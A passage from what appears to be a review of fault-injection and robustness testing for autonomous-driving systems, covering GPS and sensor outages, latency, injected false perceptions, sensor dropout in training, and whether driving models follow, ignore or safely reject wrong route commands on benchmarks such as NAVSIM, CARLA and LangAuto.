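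Four tests delete GPS messages. One deletes all of them, one deletes the first half, and one deletes the second half. The "GPS tunnel" test deletes the middle half, which imitates a tunnel in the middle of the drive. Other tests delete all gyroscope or accelerometer messages, or add a single false spike to them. The gyroscope spike adds 3 radians per second (about 170 degrees per second) to one reading, as if the car had briefly started to spin.

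In the GPS tests, the car's measured turn rate must stay within 0.2 degrees per second of the original, and its sideways tilt within 0.5 degrees, or 1.5 degrees when GPS is missing at the start. A status flag called gpsOK must switch to false when GPS messages stop and back to true when they return. After the gyroscope spike, the turn rate and tilt must stay the same, and a different flag must temporarily warn of bad input. Without any gyroscope messages, the program must report a turn rate of zero and mark its sensors as faulty. The programmers note that their filter doesn't yet handle small accelerometer spikes as well as small gyroscope spikes.

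These are sensible tests of whether the program detects a fault and remains stable, but none of them checks the car's position. The turn rate comes mainly from the gyroscope, so deleting GPS should hardly change it. The program could pass the tunnel test with a position estimate 100 metres off, as long as gpsOK changed at the right moments.

The tests can't show how the car would drive, either, because they only replay a recording. A correct warning flag is useful only if another program reads it and slows the car or alerts the driver, and the localisation tests don't check whether that happens. They also use a single recording, so they cover only one receiver, one road and one day's weather.

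The software company Qodo published a copy of the test file, apparently from a later version, that contains tests with false sensor timestamps but no GPS tests. In that version, the localisation program seems to output only the car's motion and orientation, which a lane-keeping system needs more than it needs the car's position on a map.

### Cutting the camera on a moving vehicle

In a closed-loop test, cutting off sensor data can leave the vehicle in the wrong place, and it then has to recover. Seshan (2020), then a tenth-grade student in Pennsylvania, measured this on a model car at about 1:30 scale. The car used a small camera and a steering program to follow a black line on a two-metre board. It moved at 0.25 m/s, equivalent to roughly 25 km/h for a full-sized car.

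Every three seconds, Seshan switched the camera off for a set time of up to one second. After each cut, he recorded the next five readings of the car's distance from the line and its steering correction. Both grew with the length of the cut. They also varied more, because the car had to make abrupt corrections to return to the line. With cuts of 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, the car could not complete the 100-second run. At full scale, a car would travel about seven metres without sight of the road during a one-second cut.

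The car with the 0.8-second cuts crashed after 30 seconds, and the car with the longer cuts lasted 53. Seshan reports only one crash time for each length, so the difference probably comes from where on the track the cuts happened to fall. The experiment shows that this car's limit is below 0.8 seconds, though only for this track and speed.

He then tried random cuts, in which the program divided time into 0.4-second intervals and switched the camera off in each one with a fixed probability. At a probability of 30%, the car could no longer follow the track. This fits the first experiment, because at 30%, two or more intervals in a row will fail about 16 times in 100 seconds, and each of these outages lasts at least 0.8 seconds. An average failure rate is therefore of little use unless the tester also gives the length of the individual outages.

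Seshan's system, Horus, added two fixed cameras that watched the track from outside and sent steering advice to the car. With all three cameras, the car tolerated a failure rate of 40%, but only when the program weighted each camera's advice by its confidence. When the program followed only the camera with the highest confidence, the car swung from side to side as control passed between cameras. A plain average also did poorly because it gave cameras with a bad view as much weight as the others. These tests were easier than a test with a frozen image would have been, because a failed camera always reported an error and the control program could leave out its advice.

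### Why a blind planner can score well in an open-loop test

Testers often run the same faults on recorded data, which is much cheaper. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested an end-to-end model called BridgeAD this way on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The test measured how far the model's planned path was from the human driver's and how often it would have hit something.

| Camera images | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
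|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| All images blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

Losing every camera except the front one raised the path error by only 15%, but the collision rate more than doubled. With blank images, the collision rate was 20 times the normal rate but still under 2%. An open-loop test covers only a few seconds, and in most recorded scenes a car can probably carry on as before for that long without hitting anything, so the low rate does not show that a car can drive safely without camera images.

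Closed-loop testing removes that protection. *Bridging Past and Future* also lists Bench2Drive results for AD-MLP, a planner that uses the car's own recent motion and no camera images. AD-MLP had a Driving Score of 18.05 and completed no routes successfully. BridgeAD with working cameras scored 50.06 and succeeded on 22.73% of routes. AD-MLP is a different, much simpler model, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how BridgeAD would drive without cameras.

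*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested five models in closed loop on ten Bench2Drive routes, first with clean images and then with strong random noise added. In a third set of runs, the images were still noisy, but the models adjusted to them while driving, a method called test-time adaptation. All five models had higher Driving Scores with adaptation than in the noisy runs without it.

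This comparison has the right three parts, but it covers only ten routes, so the success rate can change only in steps of ten percentage points. Where the researchers tried several configurations of a model, they reported the one that scored highest after adaptation, which favours their method. In their separate open-loop analysis, adaptation reduced the largest errors most but worsened the results in some scenes.

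### Late data

The usual CARLA test hides the effects of slow computation, because the simulated world pauses while the agent calculates its next move. On a road, other cars keep moving during the calculation, so the agent's plan is out of date by the time it is ready.

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) measured the effect of delay on UniAD and on VAD, another end-to-end model. In one set of tests, the researchers gave the model a fixed delay. In another, they ran the simulation in real time, so the delay was the time each calculation took on their computer. Delay substantially affected driving in both sets of tests. UniAD's Driving Score was clearly lower in real time than with a fixed delay, even when it processed the same number of images per second on average.

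The difference came from occasional very slow calculations. Suppose a model needs 0.1 seconds each for nine images and 1.1 seconds for the tenth, an average of 0.2 seconds. At 15 m/s, a car with a constant delay of 0.2 seconds drives three metres before each new plan, but during the slow calculation it drives 16.5 metres on the old one. The average delay does not reflect the danger if a pedestrian steps out during that time.

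VAD's calculation times varied less than UniAD's, but it drove faster, which made it more sensitive to delay. A slower car has more time to react, so a tester who compares two agents under the same delay should also report their speeds.

### Injecting false perceptions

Corrupting camera images tests only vehicles that use cameras. A test that alters the results of perception, such as the list of nearby vehicles and their positions, works with any sensors. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues built such a test in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They use "hallucination" for any false perception that reaches the control software, including a failure to perceive something real.

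Their simulated car has to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles have the right of way. Those vehicles travel at up to 54 km/h, and the car must find a gap between them. A run ends when the car has crossed, caused a collision, or stopped for good because it found no safe gap. The simulator supplies the true positions of the other vehicles, and the test program then distorts them in one of six ways:

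- Missed detection removes one vehicle from the list.
- Phantom perception adds a vehicle that doesn't exist.
- A blind region removes every vehicle within an angle of 40 to 60 degrees on the left, where the traffic comes from.
- Angular drift rotates the positions by 5 to 25 degrees, as a badly aligned camera would.
- Latency delays the positions by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.
- Linear drift makes every vehicle appear nearer or further away by the same percentage.

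Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 simulations without distortion and 9,661 with it. Five of the six distortions significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, linear drift, reduced the car's smallest distance to other vehicles, but the rise in collisions was not statistically significant.

The formula for linear drift suggests why. If d is a vehicle's true distance from the junction, the car perceives

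d′ = d × (1 + u)

where u is a random number between −1 and 1 that stays the same for the whole run. With u = 0.5, a vehicle 100 metres from the junction appears to be 150 metres away, but one 10 metres away appears to be at 15. The error shrinks just as the vehicle becomes dangerous. When u is negative, vehicles seem closer than they are, which may simply make the car wait. A fixed error of several metres, as a bad satellite fix might produce, would not shrink in this way, so the result doesn't show that position errors are harmless.

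The 0.58-second delay makes a vehicle approaching the junction at 54 km/h appear to the self-driving car 8.7 metres, or about two car lengths, further from the junction than it really is.

The timing of the faults makes the results harder to interpret. For a "permanent" fault, the program determines once, at the start of the run, whether the fault occurs. At the lowest setting the probability is 1%, so about 99 in 100 of those runs contain no fault. Counting all of them as runs with a hallucination would understate how dangerous the fault is when it occurs. For an "intermittent" fault, the program determines this again in every cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds. At a 10% setting, a vehicle therefore disappears for about one cycle in ten and usually reappears in the next. A real detector that loses a vehicle because of glare or a passing lorry is more likely to lose it for many images in a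 row.

The test starts from the true positions, so it also doesn't measure how likely each false perception is with real sensors. It can show that a missed vehicle leads to crashes at this junction, but a carmaker would still need to know how often its own sensors miss vehicles.

### Several faults in a row

Most tests inject one fault at a time, but real faults can follow one another closely. *Implementation and Simulation of Sequential Adverse Condition Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes five scenarios in CARLA, modelled on a bridge and an underpass in Busan and a test track in Daegu, South Korea. Four of them combine two hazards. In one, the car enters an underpass at about 48 km/h, loses all satellite signals, and comes out into dense fog. Another replaces the fog with heavy rain. A third adds a tunnel that the real test track doesn't have, again with fog at the exit.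 In the fourth, large vehicles block the sensors' view before heavy rain begins.

The order matters for localisation. The position estimate is most uncertain at the end of an underpass, where the car needs its cameras and lidar to check the first new satellite fix. Fog weakens those sensors. Separate tests of a satellite outage and of fog would miss this problem, because in each test the car can still rely on the other source.

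CARLA can draw fog and rain but does not reduce the quality of the sensor data by itself, so the researchers used their own program to do that. In fog with visibility of 100 metres or less, the program cuts the lidar signal's strength to 35% of normal and removes 15% of the measured points. In rain of at least 30 mm an hour, it cuts the strength to 60% and removes 25% of the points. The researchers say these values are simplified and may not match how real sensors respond.

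The researchers have not yet run a driving system through the scenarios, so there are no results. The scenarios also restore the satellite signal fully at the tunnel exit, leaving out the false positions that can follow a real tunnel. Fog would do the most harm while the vehicle is receiving those false positions.

### Sensor dropout in training

Developers also remove sensor data on purpose while training a model. The idea comes from dropout, a standard training method that switches off random units inside a neural network so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Sensor dropout switches off a whole input. In some training examples, for instance, the model gets no lidar data or one camera is blank, and it still has to produce the right path. Ordinary recordings contain few such failures, so a model trained only on those recordings gets little practice at handling missing data.

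Sensor dropout could make a model drive worse when every sensor works, as is the case on most trips. If a car has six cameras and the developer blanks each one independently in 10% of training examples, all six work in only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the examples. The model therefore trains on fewer complete examples and may learn to rely less on its best sensor. Anyone who reports a gain from sensor dropout should also report the model's score on clean data, alongside the score of the same model trained without dropout.

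In *RCP-Bench*, Du, Qu and colleagues (2025) propose two training strategies of this kind, RCP-Drop and RCP-Mix, for vehicles that share sensor data. They also find that the number of cameras and connected vehicles affects how well such a system copes with corrupted data.

Sensor dropout during training changes how a model responds to missing data, so a test that uses the same faults will overstate how well the finished model handles sensor failures. A model trained on thousands of blank images may recognise a blank image as a failure and ignore it, but drive badly when the camera freezes and keeps supplying a normal-looking image of the road from two seconds earlier. The length of the fault can also differ, because training often removes data from separate, short examples, which give the model little practice at driving for 20 seconds without a sensor.

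### Are programmed outages too easy?

The main objection to all these tests is that a programmed cut removes a perfect signal all at once and later restores it fully, unlike a real failure. In a city or on the way into a tunnel, the signal gets worse gradually and comes and goes, and the receiver reports positions distorted by reflected signals as if they were normal.

In *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor*, Merryman-Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving tractor they designed for rice fields, where the crop can block satellite signals, and tested only in simulation. The program cut the satellite signal for exactly 20 seconds while the tractor drove at 0.3 m/s, and the tractor continued by dead reckoning. They acknowledge that their simulation doesn't capture real signal loss, which they describe as "gradual, intermittent, and correlated with multipath geometry" (multipath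 means reflected signals).

The paper gives a position error of 2.46 metres at the end of the outage, but also lists the absence of such a figure among its limitations. If the figure is right, it is a poor result, because the tractor had travelled only six metres. The simulated sensor noise cannot easily explain it. Even a constant wheel-speed error of 0.02 m/s, the size of the random noise in the simulation, would add up to just 0.4 metres in 20 seconds. The fault was probably in the filter or its settings. The tractor still stayed within 0.3 metres of the middle of its row, because it steered by lidar rather than by its estimated position.

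A clean cut is also the kind of fault the tractor's software is designed to detect. The software switches to dead reckoning after more than two seconds without a satellite position, and in the test it did so about two seconds after the cut, as intended. But if reflected signals made the receiver deliver a badly wrong position every second and a half, the software would never switch and would keep using the false positions.

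A programmed signal cut also starts from a good position, but a real receiver may supply several bad positions just before it loses the signal. On the Nanjing drive in the previous section, the largest errors along the road occurred at the entrances of two steep tunnels. A cut on a flat simulated road would not reproduce those errors.

The UniAD results on delay support the objection, since an irregular delay did more damage than a regular one with the same average rate. The delay was in calculation, not satellite reception, but the same probably applies to lost satellite signals, because the worst moments cause the crashes and a smooth, programmed fault leaves them out.

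Real loss isn't always harder, though. In many streets the receiver loses only some of its satellites, so a total cut of the same length would be a more severe test. Testers can also vary the length of a programmed cut between runs, as Seshan did, to find the length at which the vehicle starts to fail. If a vehicle leaves the road after a clean one-second cut, there is little reason to expect it to cope with a messier one. Passing the clean test is much weaker evidence that it can cope with real loss, because the fault may have been easy to detect and the vehicle may have had an accurate position when the cut began.

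Merryman-Smith and colleagues plan to replace their programmed cut with satellite data recorded in real rice fields, under crops at different stages of growth. This would make the loss more realistic. In a closed-loop test, however, the vehicle may leave the recorded path, and the recorded positions would then no longer match its location. A tester can avoid this by adding the recorded error, which is the difference between the receiver's position and the true one, to the simulated vehicle's true position. This is still an approximation, because signal reflections can change from one lane to the next.

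## Wrong turn commands, and models that ignore the route

A wrong position or a stale map can cause the driving agent to receive a wrong turn command. Testers can also send that command directly, without faking a position error. An agent that obeys every command will eventually turn where there is no road. Ignoring commands avoids this mistake, but then the agent can't take its passengers where they want to go. Several common tests can't distinguish an agent that ignores all commands from one that recognises and refuses bad ones.

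### Random errors in the commands

Wang, Ścibior and Wood tested a driving agent with wrong commands in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019), although Carton and colleagues believed in 2021 that nobody had yet done so. They used a set of CARLA trips through two towns with no other traffic. A planner sent the agent one of four commands (stay in lane, go straight, turn left, turn right), and a trip succeeded if the car reached its destination. They then repeated the trips with 10% of the commands changed at random. A changed command might be a left turn instead of a right, or a turn on a straight road with no junction.

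| Model | Success with correct commands (training town / new town) | Success with 10% of commands changed |
|---|---|---|
| Command as a plain input | 56% / 32% | 13% / 7% |
| Branched network | 73% / 54% | 16% / 11% |
| Branched network with hand-written corrections | 84% / 61% | 19% / 10% |
| NDID (their own model, without branches) | 88% / 71% | 18% / 11% |
| CANDID (NDID trained on wrong commands) | not reported | 83% / 65% |

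Wang and colleagues report that the first four models reliably failed when given a bad command, and succeeded only on very short trips. If each command has a 10% chance of being wrong and one wrong command is enough to cause a crash, an agent that trusts its commands will complete a 15-command trip 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of the time, even if it otherwise drives perfectly.

CANDID did better because its training data included wrong commands. Wang and colleagues added these to copies of existing recordings, so they needed no new driving. They copied moments in which the driver was keeping to the lane, once with each of the three other commands, and kept staying in lane as the correct response. In copies of moments at junctions, they replaced the turn command with "stay in lane" and kept the driver's actual turn as the correct response. The model thus learned to distinguish the command it receives from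 the one it should carry out. When the planner sent only "stay in lane" at a T-junction, the other four models drove into the barrier, while CANDID turned right.

Some of the errors in CANDID's test were of kinds it had trained on, so its result looks better than it would with unfamiliar errors. Its training data included no junctions where the command named a direction that didn't exist, and the paper doesn't report such cases separately. The paper also gives no score for correct commands, so it is hard to tell whether CANDID became less likely to follow them. Any drop must be small, since it still reached its destination on 83% of trips in the training town.

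Designers had moved to branches because models like the first one in the table often ignored their commands. Yet that model also left a straight road when the command was to turn. A network can apparently ignore commands at junctions, where it needs them, and still follow a wrong one on a straight road, so obedience should not be treated as a fixed trait.

### The wrong-command benchmark

Carton and colleagues gave wrong commands only at junctions. They ran their tests in CARLA's Town01, where their own agents had trained, and set them at noon in clear weather with no other traffic. They chose ten junctions with no right turn, ten with no left turn, and ten with no road straight ahead, which cover the three ways of approaching a T-junction. Each run began just before the junction.

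Every agent approached each junction twice, once with a command for the missing direction and once with the "follow lane" command still running, as if the navigation system had not detected the junction. This gives 60 runs per agent. A run counted as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction. It counted as safe if the car stopped before the junction or took any road that existed.

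Two of the five agents, Learning by Cheating (LBC) and MaRLn, were among the best of their time. LBC learned by imitating an expert that could see the full layout of the town. MaRLn learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward for good driving, using a separately trained network that recognises the road and traffic lights. Carton and colleagues trained the other three, also by reinforcement learning. The first received perfect labels from the simulator for each part of the view, such as road, lane marking or pavement, instead of camera images. The second and third used camera images, but the third also had to label them while it learned to drive.

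Each junction column in the table shows the number of unsafe runs out of ten, first with the impossible command and then with "follow lane".

| Agent | Ordinary trips completed (training conditions / new town and weather) | No right turn | No left turn | No road ahead | Unsafe runs out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | 100% / 100% | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 10, 8 | 23 |
| MaRLn | 100% / 98% | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 13 |
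| Perfect labels | 100% / 100% | 0, 0 | 10, 6 | 9, 10 | 35 |
| Camera | 82% / 40% | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 7, 4 | 16 |
| Camera and labelling task | 90% / 68% | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 3 |

Agents' scores on ordinary trips did not predict how well they handled bad commands. The agent with perfect labels completed every ordinary trip but failed more than half of the runs with bad commands. The agent that failed the fewest of those runs completed only 68% of ordinary trips in the new town and weather.

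Some unsafe runs were worse than others. With no road ahead and the command "go straight", LBC usually drove into whatever was in front of it. MaRLn also failed all ten of these runs, but it rarely hit anything and mostly stopped in the junction. Stopping there is harmless in an empty town, but on a real road the car might be hit from the side. The benchmark had no traffic, so it can't show how likely that is.

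Carton and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the behavior of the agent with perfect labels. It could always see the lane markings, so it never had to learn to drive by anything else. Town01 has no markings inside its junctions, so the agent starts to turn as commanded and then lines itself up with the markings of the road it is joining. When that road doesn't exist, the agent has nothing to correct its path with. The camera agents had trained on images in which blur and heavy rain sometimes hid the markings, so they had learned to use the pavement and other features as well. Carton and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by randomly hiding some of the labels during training, but they did not do so themselves.

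### How much the 60 runs can show

The best agent had 3 unsafe runs and MaRLn had 13. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for their failure rates would be about 2–14% and 13–34%. These barely overlap, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

The runs are not independent, though. The tests used the same 30 junctions for both commands, and an agent tends to do the same thing at every junction of the same type. Of the 30 results in the table, 18 are either none out of ten or ten out of ten. Ten runs at ten similar junctions may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three would. The entire gap between MaRLn and the best agent comes from the command to go straight with no road ahead, where MaRLn failed ten times and the other agent never did. In the other 50 runs, each agent failed three times.

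This matters for Carton and colleagues' conclusion that an agent becomes more robust by learning to understand the scene and to drive at the same time. They contrast their best agent with MaRLn, whose recognition network stayed fixed while the agent learned to drive, but that comparison rests on the one situation. The comparison between their own two camera agents, which had 16 and 3 unsafe runs, is better evidence. However, the weaker agent's network had also learned to label images, though before the agent learned to drive. They also trained only one agent of each design, and results from reinforcement learning can differ considerably between training runs. Their explanation may well be right, but tests of five agents in one town can't establish it.

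The 60 runs don't rule out the possibility that the best agent was ignoring its commands, because an agent that always took whichever road it saw would have passed them all. This is unlikely, though, because the agent also completed 90% of the ordinary trips under training conditions. Those trips end at a set destination, which it could hardly have reached so often without following turn commands.

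### Transfuser without a route

A NAVSIM score doesn't provide the same reassurance, because the agent plans only four seconds of driving and doesn't have to reach a destination. Hua and colleagues changed the commands for Transfuser, an end-to-end model that uses cameras and lidar, and compared the scores.

| Command given to Transfuser | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Correct | 84.0 |
| None | 84.4 |
| Random | 84.7 |
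| Always "left" | 84.3 |
| Always "right" | 84.4 |
| Always "forward" | 84.2 |

The interpretation depends on whether the commands were changed only in the test or in training as well. If only in the test, then the commands had almost no effect on a model that had trained with correct ones. If also in training, each model had trained from the start with commands that carried no useful information. The result would then be about NAVSIM, where a model can score 84 without usable information about where it is supposed to go.

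Hua and colleagues don't say outright which it was, but they state that they obtained all the results "under identical training parameters", so they probably trained a new model for each row. If so, the five altered rows all repeat the same experiment, because neither a random command nor a constant one contains any information about the route. Their scores range from 84.2 to 84.7, which gives an idea of how much chance alone can change the result. The apparent gain from removing the command is probably chance too. The officially released Transfuser scored 83.4 when Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, which is another sign that differences of half a point mean little.

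Hua and colleagues found the same with their own model, which scored 85.9 without any navigation information and 86.1 with commands. It reached 88.2 when given a path of four points along the road and text like that of a navigation app. The model may have begun to use its route, but the gain may also have come from the points showing it where the centre of the road is. Part of the gain came from leaving the drivable area less often, which fits the second explanation.

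A separate demonstration used the released version of Transfuser and changed the command only at test time. At an open junction where the human driver had turned right, the model followed neither "go forward" nor "turn left". At a roundabout where the driver had turned left, the command "turn right" made the model plan a path to the right, against the traffic. So the released model does use its command, at least sometimes.

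Two scenes can't show how often this happens, and an average score wouldn't either. NAVSIM has 12,146 test scenes, so one extra scene with a score of zero lowers the average by less than 0.01 points.

### Why NAVSIM hides a missing route

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model needs to plan a turn in NAVSIM. In about half of the turn scenes, the car is already turning when the scene starts, and every model tested continued the turn. In the rest, the shape of the road and the car's recent motion usually indicate the turn. Even a model trained without route information planned a turn in 83% of those remaining scenes.

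A model that misses the turn may lose very few points. In one scene, the driver turned right by 50 degrees, but the version of the model that had no route planned to go almost straight on. Its planned path was still on the road after four seconds, and the plan scored 0.95 out of 1. The other version, which had a route, planned the turn and scored 0.98.

PDMS includes a term for progress along the route, but Wu and colleagues explain that a plan that goes the wrong way only loses some points and never fails outright. The term takes the end of the planned path, finds the nearest point on the centre line of the driver's route, and measures how far along the route that point lies. A car that misses a turn therefore still gets credit for everything up to the junction, and often for a little beyond it.

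Gao and colleagues tested a model called garage, which normally receives three points on its route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Its developers have also released a version trained without them. That version scored less than 0.5 points lower on NAVSIM v2. The difference appeared in closed-loop driving, when Gao and colleagues ran both versions in three simulators that rebuild real recorded drives and counted how many turns each completed without leaving the road, crashing, stalling or missing the turn.

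| Simulator | Turns passed with route | Turns passed without route |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| Odyssey | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| HUGSIM | 51.3% | 22.7% |

The version without a route comes from an earlier stage of training, so the missing route may not explain the whole loss. It does explain a good part of the loss, because on HUGSIM this version went straight on or turned the wrong way in 39% of attempts.

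WA-JEPA, another model in the study, does receive a command but hardly uses it. When Gao and colleagues swapped "left" for "right" at a T-junction, the direction at the end of its planned path changed by less than one degree, compared with about 80 degrees for UniAD. They attribute WA-JEPA's weak response to the training data, in which the car's past motion already reveals 78% of the turns. Even with the command set to "straight", WA-JEPA still planned the driver's turn in 279 of 300 test scenes.

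Despite this, WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM, more than any other model. Many junctions offer only one way on. On Odyssey, WA-JEPA took the correct exit at 86% of these junctions, and at 65% of those that offered a choice. A model that ignores directions will therefore still pass many of the turns on a test route with few real choices.

Whether a model follows the command can also depend on speed. DrivoR, the model from *Driving on Registers* that scores almost as high as human drivers on NAVSIM, usually gave up a turn when it received the command "straight" at less than 3 m/s. At 5 m/s and above, most of its plans followed the human driver's turn even with the opposite command. Testing wrong commands only at low speed or only at normal speed would therefore give a misleading picture of whether DrivoR follows them.

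### Telling refusal from indifference

Running every test with and without the fault, as the previous section recommended, isn't enough for wrong commands. A model that ignores its command plans the same path in both runs, so its performance doesn't drop. Performance also doesn't drop if a model uses the command but detects that the road doesn't exist and drives on safely. To tell these models apart, the tester needs a third run, with a command that differs from the original but that the car can follow.

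| Agent | Original command | Impossible command | New command that is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every command | Takes the right road | Leaves the road or crashes | Takes the new road |
| Ignores commands | Takes the road that looks likeliest | Takes the road that looks likeliest | Takes the road that looks likeliest |
| Checks commands against the road | Takes the right road | Stays on a real road or stops safely | Takes the new road |

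The second and third agents differ reliably only in the last column. They can also differ in the first column, but only if the original route often departs from what the scene suggests, which it rarely does in recorded driving.

*PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests obedience and refusal together. It changed the command in recorded scenes for 23 published models. When the car could take the new route at once, the models succeeded in only 10% of cases on average, and the best model in 22%. When the right response was to wait or refuse, their average score was 57%. One model, DynVLA, never succeeded in following a new route but scored 65% on waiting and refusing, so it would have seemed fairly robust in a test of refusals alone.

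Li and colleagues count a success only when a model plans suitably for both the old and the new command and the new plan is also safe. Some of the failures are therefore bad turns rather than ignored commands. Ordinary driving scores don't help to identify which models follow new commands. Every model that scored above 85 on the same scenes with the original commands followed a new route in at most 1.8% of cases.

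### How Wu and colleagues measure obedience

A year earlier, Wu and colleagues had set out to measure whether driving models follow route commands. They searched NAVSIM for scenes where the car would reach a junction within about two seconds, and used the map to find every direction it could take there. For each direction, they worked out a route and the matching command. The resulting data set, NavControl, has 14,918 junction scenes and more than 34,000 combinations of scene and command.

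Their measure of navigation compliance, NAVI, is deliberately simple. It is 1 if the planned path ends in a lane on the commanded route and 0 if it ends anywhere else. To avoid rewarding a model that obeys by driving through a pedestrian, they multiply it by the ordinary driving score and average the result over all commands that are possible in the scene:

Controllability Measure = average of (NAVI × PDMS)

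They tested each model with ordinary training and with NavControl's extra commands added to its training data. NaviHydra is their own model, which learns to predict NAVI along with the other parts of the score. The table lists its camera-only version.

| Model | NAVI, ordinary training | NAVI, extra commands | PDMS, ordinary training | PDMS, extra commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
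| Transfuser | 67.5 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 72.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 | 74.8 | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 88.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from Hydra-MDP's score of 69.6 that the model ignores more than 30% of alternative commands. The true share is probably higher, because the average also includes the original commands, which are easy. The originals make up 1,512 of the 3,531 test cases, so a model that always took the original road would score 43. If Hydra-MDP followed every original command, it followed only about 47% of the alternatives. The same calculation gives 43% for Transfuser.

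Another weakness of NAVI is that it counts a car that stops before the junction as obedient whatever the command was, because the car is still in a lane that belongs to every possible route. Multiplying by PDMS reduces the reward for stopping but doesn't remove it, because PDMS still gives some credit to a safe plan that makes no progress.

Removing NAVI from NaviHydra's training hardly changed the model's compliance on the standard NAVSIM test with the original commands (97.8 without it and 98.0 with it), but made a large difference on NavControl (64.8 without it and 87.6 with it). The first pair of scores is for a version with lidar and the second for one with cameras only, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much. Even a direct measure of compliance is almost useless if the tester only sends the command that the driver followed.

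The models became more obedient after training on the extra commands, but all four drove less safely or less smoothly, and Transfuser's driving score fell by almost 11 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to turning, which takes more precision than driving straight. Their explanation fits the rest of the evidence. A model that ignores an awkward turn avoids the risk of making it badly, so it can score higher when the scoring doesn't check the route.

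### Instructions at real junctions

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, use a measure that deals with the problem of easy cases. They recorded drives through 117 real junctions and froze the recordings at 15, 5 and 0 metres from the stop line. At each point they asked a vision-language-action model for every legal manoeuvre, and also ran it without any instruction. For the manoeuvres that the human driver did not make, they calculated

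gain = accuracy with the instruction − accuracy without it

where the second figure is how often the model would have made the requested manoeuvre anyway. A model that ignores instructions has a gain of about zero, however well it drives. After extra training on drives guided by Google Maps, the model Alpamayo 2 Super gained 31 percentage points at 15 metres and 18 at 5 metres. The smaller gain close to the junction may mean that the car's own motion was by then pointing the model towards the driver's choice.

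On a second set of drives, in which a passenger gave directions, the same extra training reduced the four tested models' path errors by 23 to 59%, but it had no consistent effect on how much the instructions mattered. The models had become better at predicting what the driver would do, but not necessarily at doing what the passenger asked. Qwen-Drive followed alternative manoeuvres more reliably when given a fixed command than when given a sentence. The drives with a passenger all took place in one city, with the same person giving directions.

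### When a model relies too much on its route

Gao and colleagues found the opposite problem in a model of their own, which they built from openpilot's lane-keeping software and trained to make turns. To improve it, they pushed the simulated car off its line near junctions and trained the model to steer back. The model learned to do this partly by following the route it was given. When they shifted the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the model's planned path moved by 38% of that distance, or about 0.7 metres. The planned path of a comparison model, trained for just as long but without these exercises, moved about half as far.

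On Odyssey, the supplied route can lie several metres outside the lane at corners. Gao and colleagues picked 12 turns there that their model had driven cleanly before the new training. After the training, it managed only 2 of them with the supplied route but 11 with an accurate one, so it could still turn.

They then repeated the training with routes that were deliberately wrong in two out of three drives, while the correct response was still to return to the true lane. This is close to what Wang and colleagues had done with turn commands in 2019. When the route was shifted sideways, the model now moved by only 18% of the shift, about the same as the comparison model. With Odyssey's own route, it recovered some of the lost turns and drove 6 of the 12 cleanly. The other 6 still failed because the route led to the right road but was drawn in the wrong place.

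## Directions that are unsafe to follow in the scene ahead

A direction can match the road and still be dangerous to follow. For example, a command to turn left at a crossroads is unsafe while a lorry is coming the other way. The agent has to check the command against current traffic, and often it should wait a few seconds and then turn rather than refuse the command.

Spoken instructions make such conflicts more likely, because an inattentive passenger may ask for something unsafe in the current scene, as Xie and colleagues point out.

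### Misleading sentences from 2019 to 2023

Roh, Paxton and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions*, taught an agent in CARLA to drive by sentences such as "take the second left". To collect realistic directions, they had people play a game in which one player steered without a map and the other gave directions. The players made many mistakes, and the researchers had to prune the sentences by hand before training on them.

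Roh and colleagues' driving agent uses a high-level network to turn a sentence of directions into a series of manoeuvres, and a low-level network to steer the car through each one. Some test sentences gave directions that the road ruled out, such as "go straight" at a T-junction. The researchers had trained the agent to stop if it couldn't go straight, and to go straight if it couldn't turn. With misleading one-step instructions, every version succeeded every time. With two-step instructions in a new town, a version whose high-level network received only the sentence succeeded 65% of the time, while the full model, whose high-level network also received an image of the road, succeeded 93% of the time. That image was a perfect outline of the road from the simulator, so the agent never had to work out from a camera picture whether the road existed.

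*LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a driving model of that name and a CARLA benchmark called LangAuto, in which agents receive their route only as sentences. About 5% of the time, LangAuto gives a misleading instruction for one or two seconds, such as to change to the left lane on a single-lane road. The agent should keep driving safely until the next correct instruction.

LMDrive is trained to reject misleading instructions by treating them as already completed. At each step, the model predicts a path and whether it has completed the current instruction. In the training data, Shao and colleagues marked misleading instructions as completed after about one second. They show one example, in which the model slows down and stays on a safe path after an instruction to turn right from a left-only lane. But they don't score the misleading moments separately, and a car that followed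 a bad instruction for one second might barely leave its lane. The LangAuto score therefore can't show how often the model rejects such instructions.

### The same route with different words

Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, isolated the effect of the words. They ran LMDrive and a related model, BEVDriver, on LangAuto routes with the original instructions. They then repeated each route with the same weather, traffic density and random seed, and changed only the text. They wrote eight variants in each of four families:

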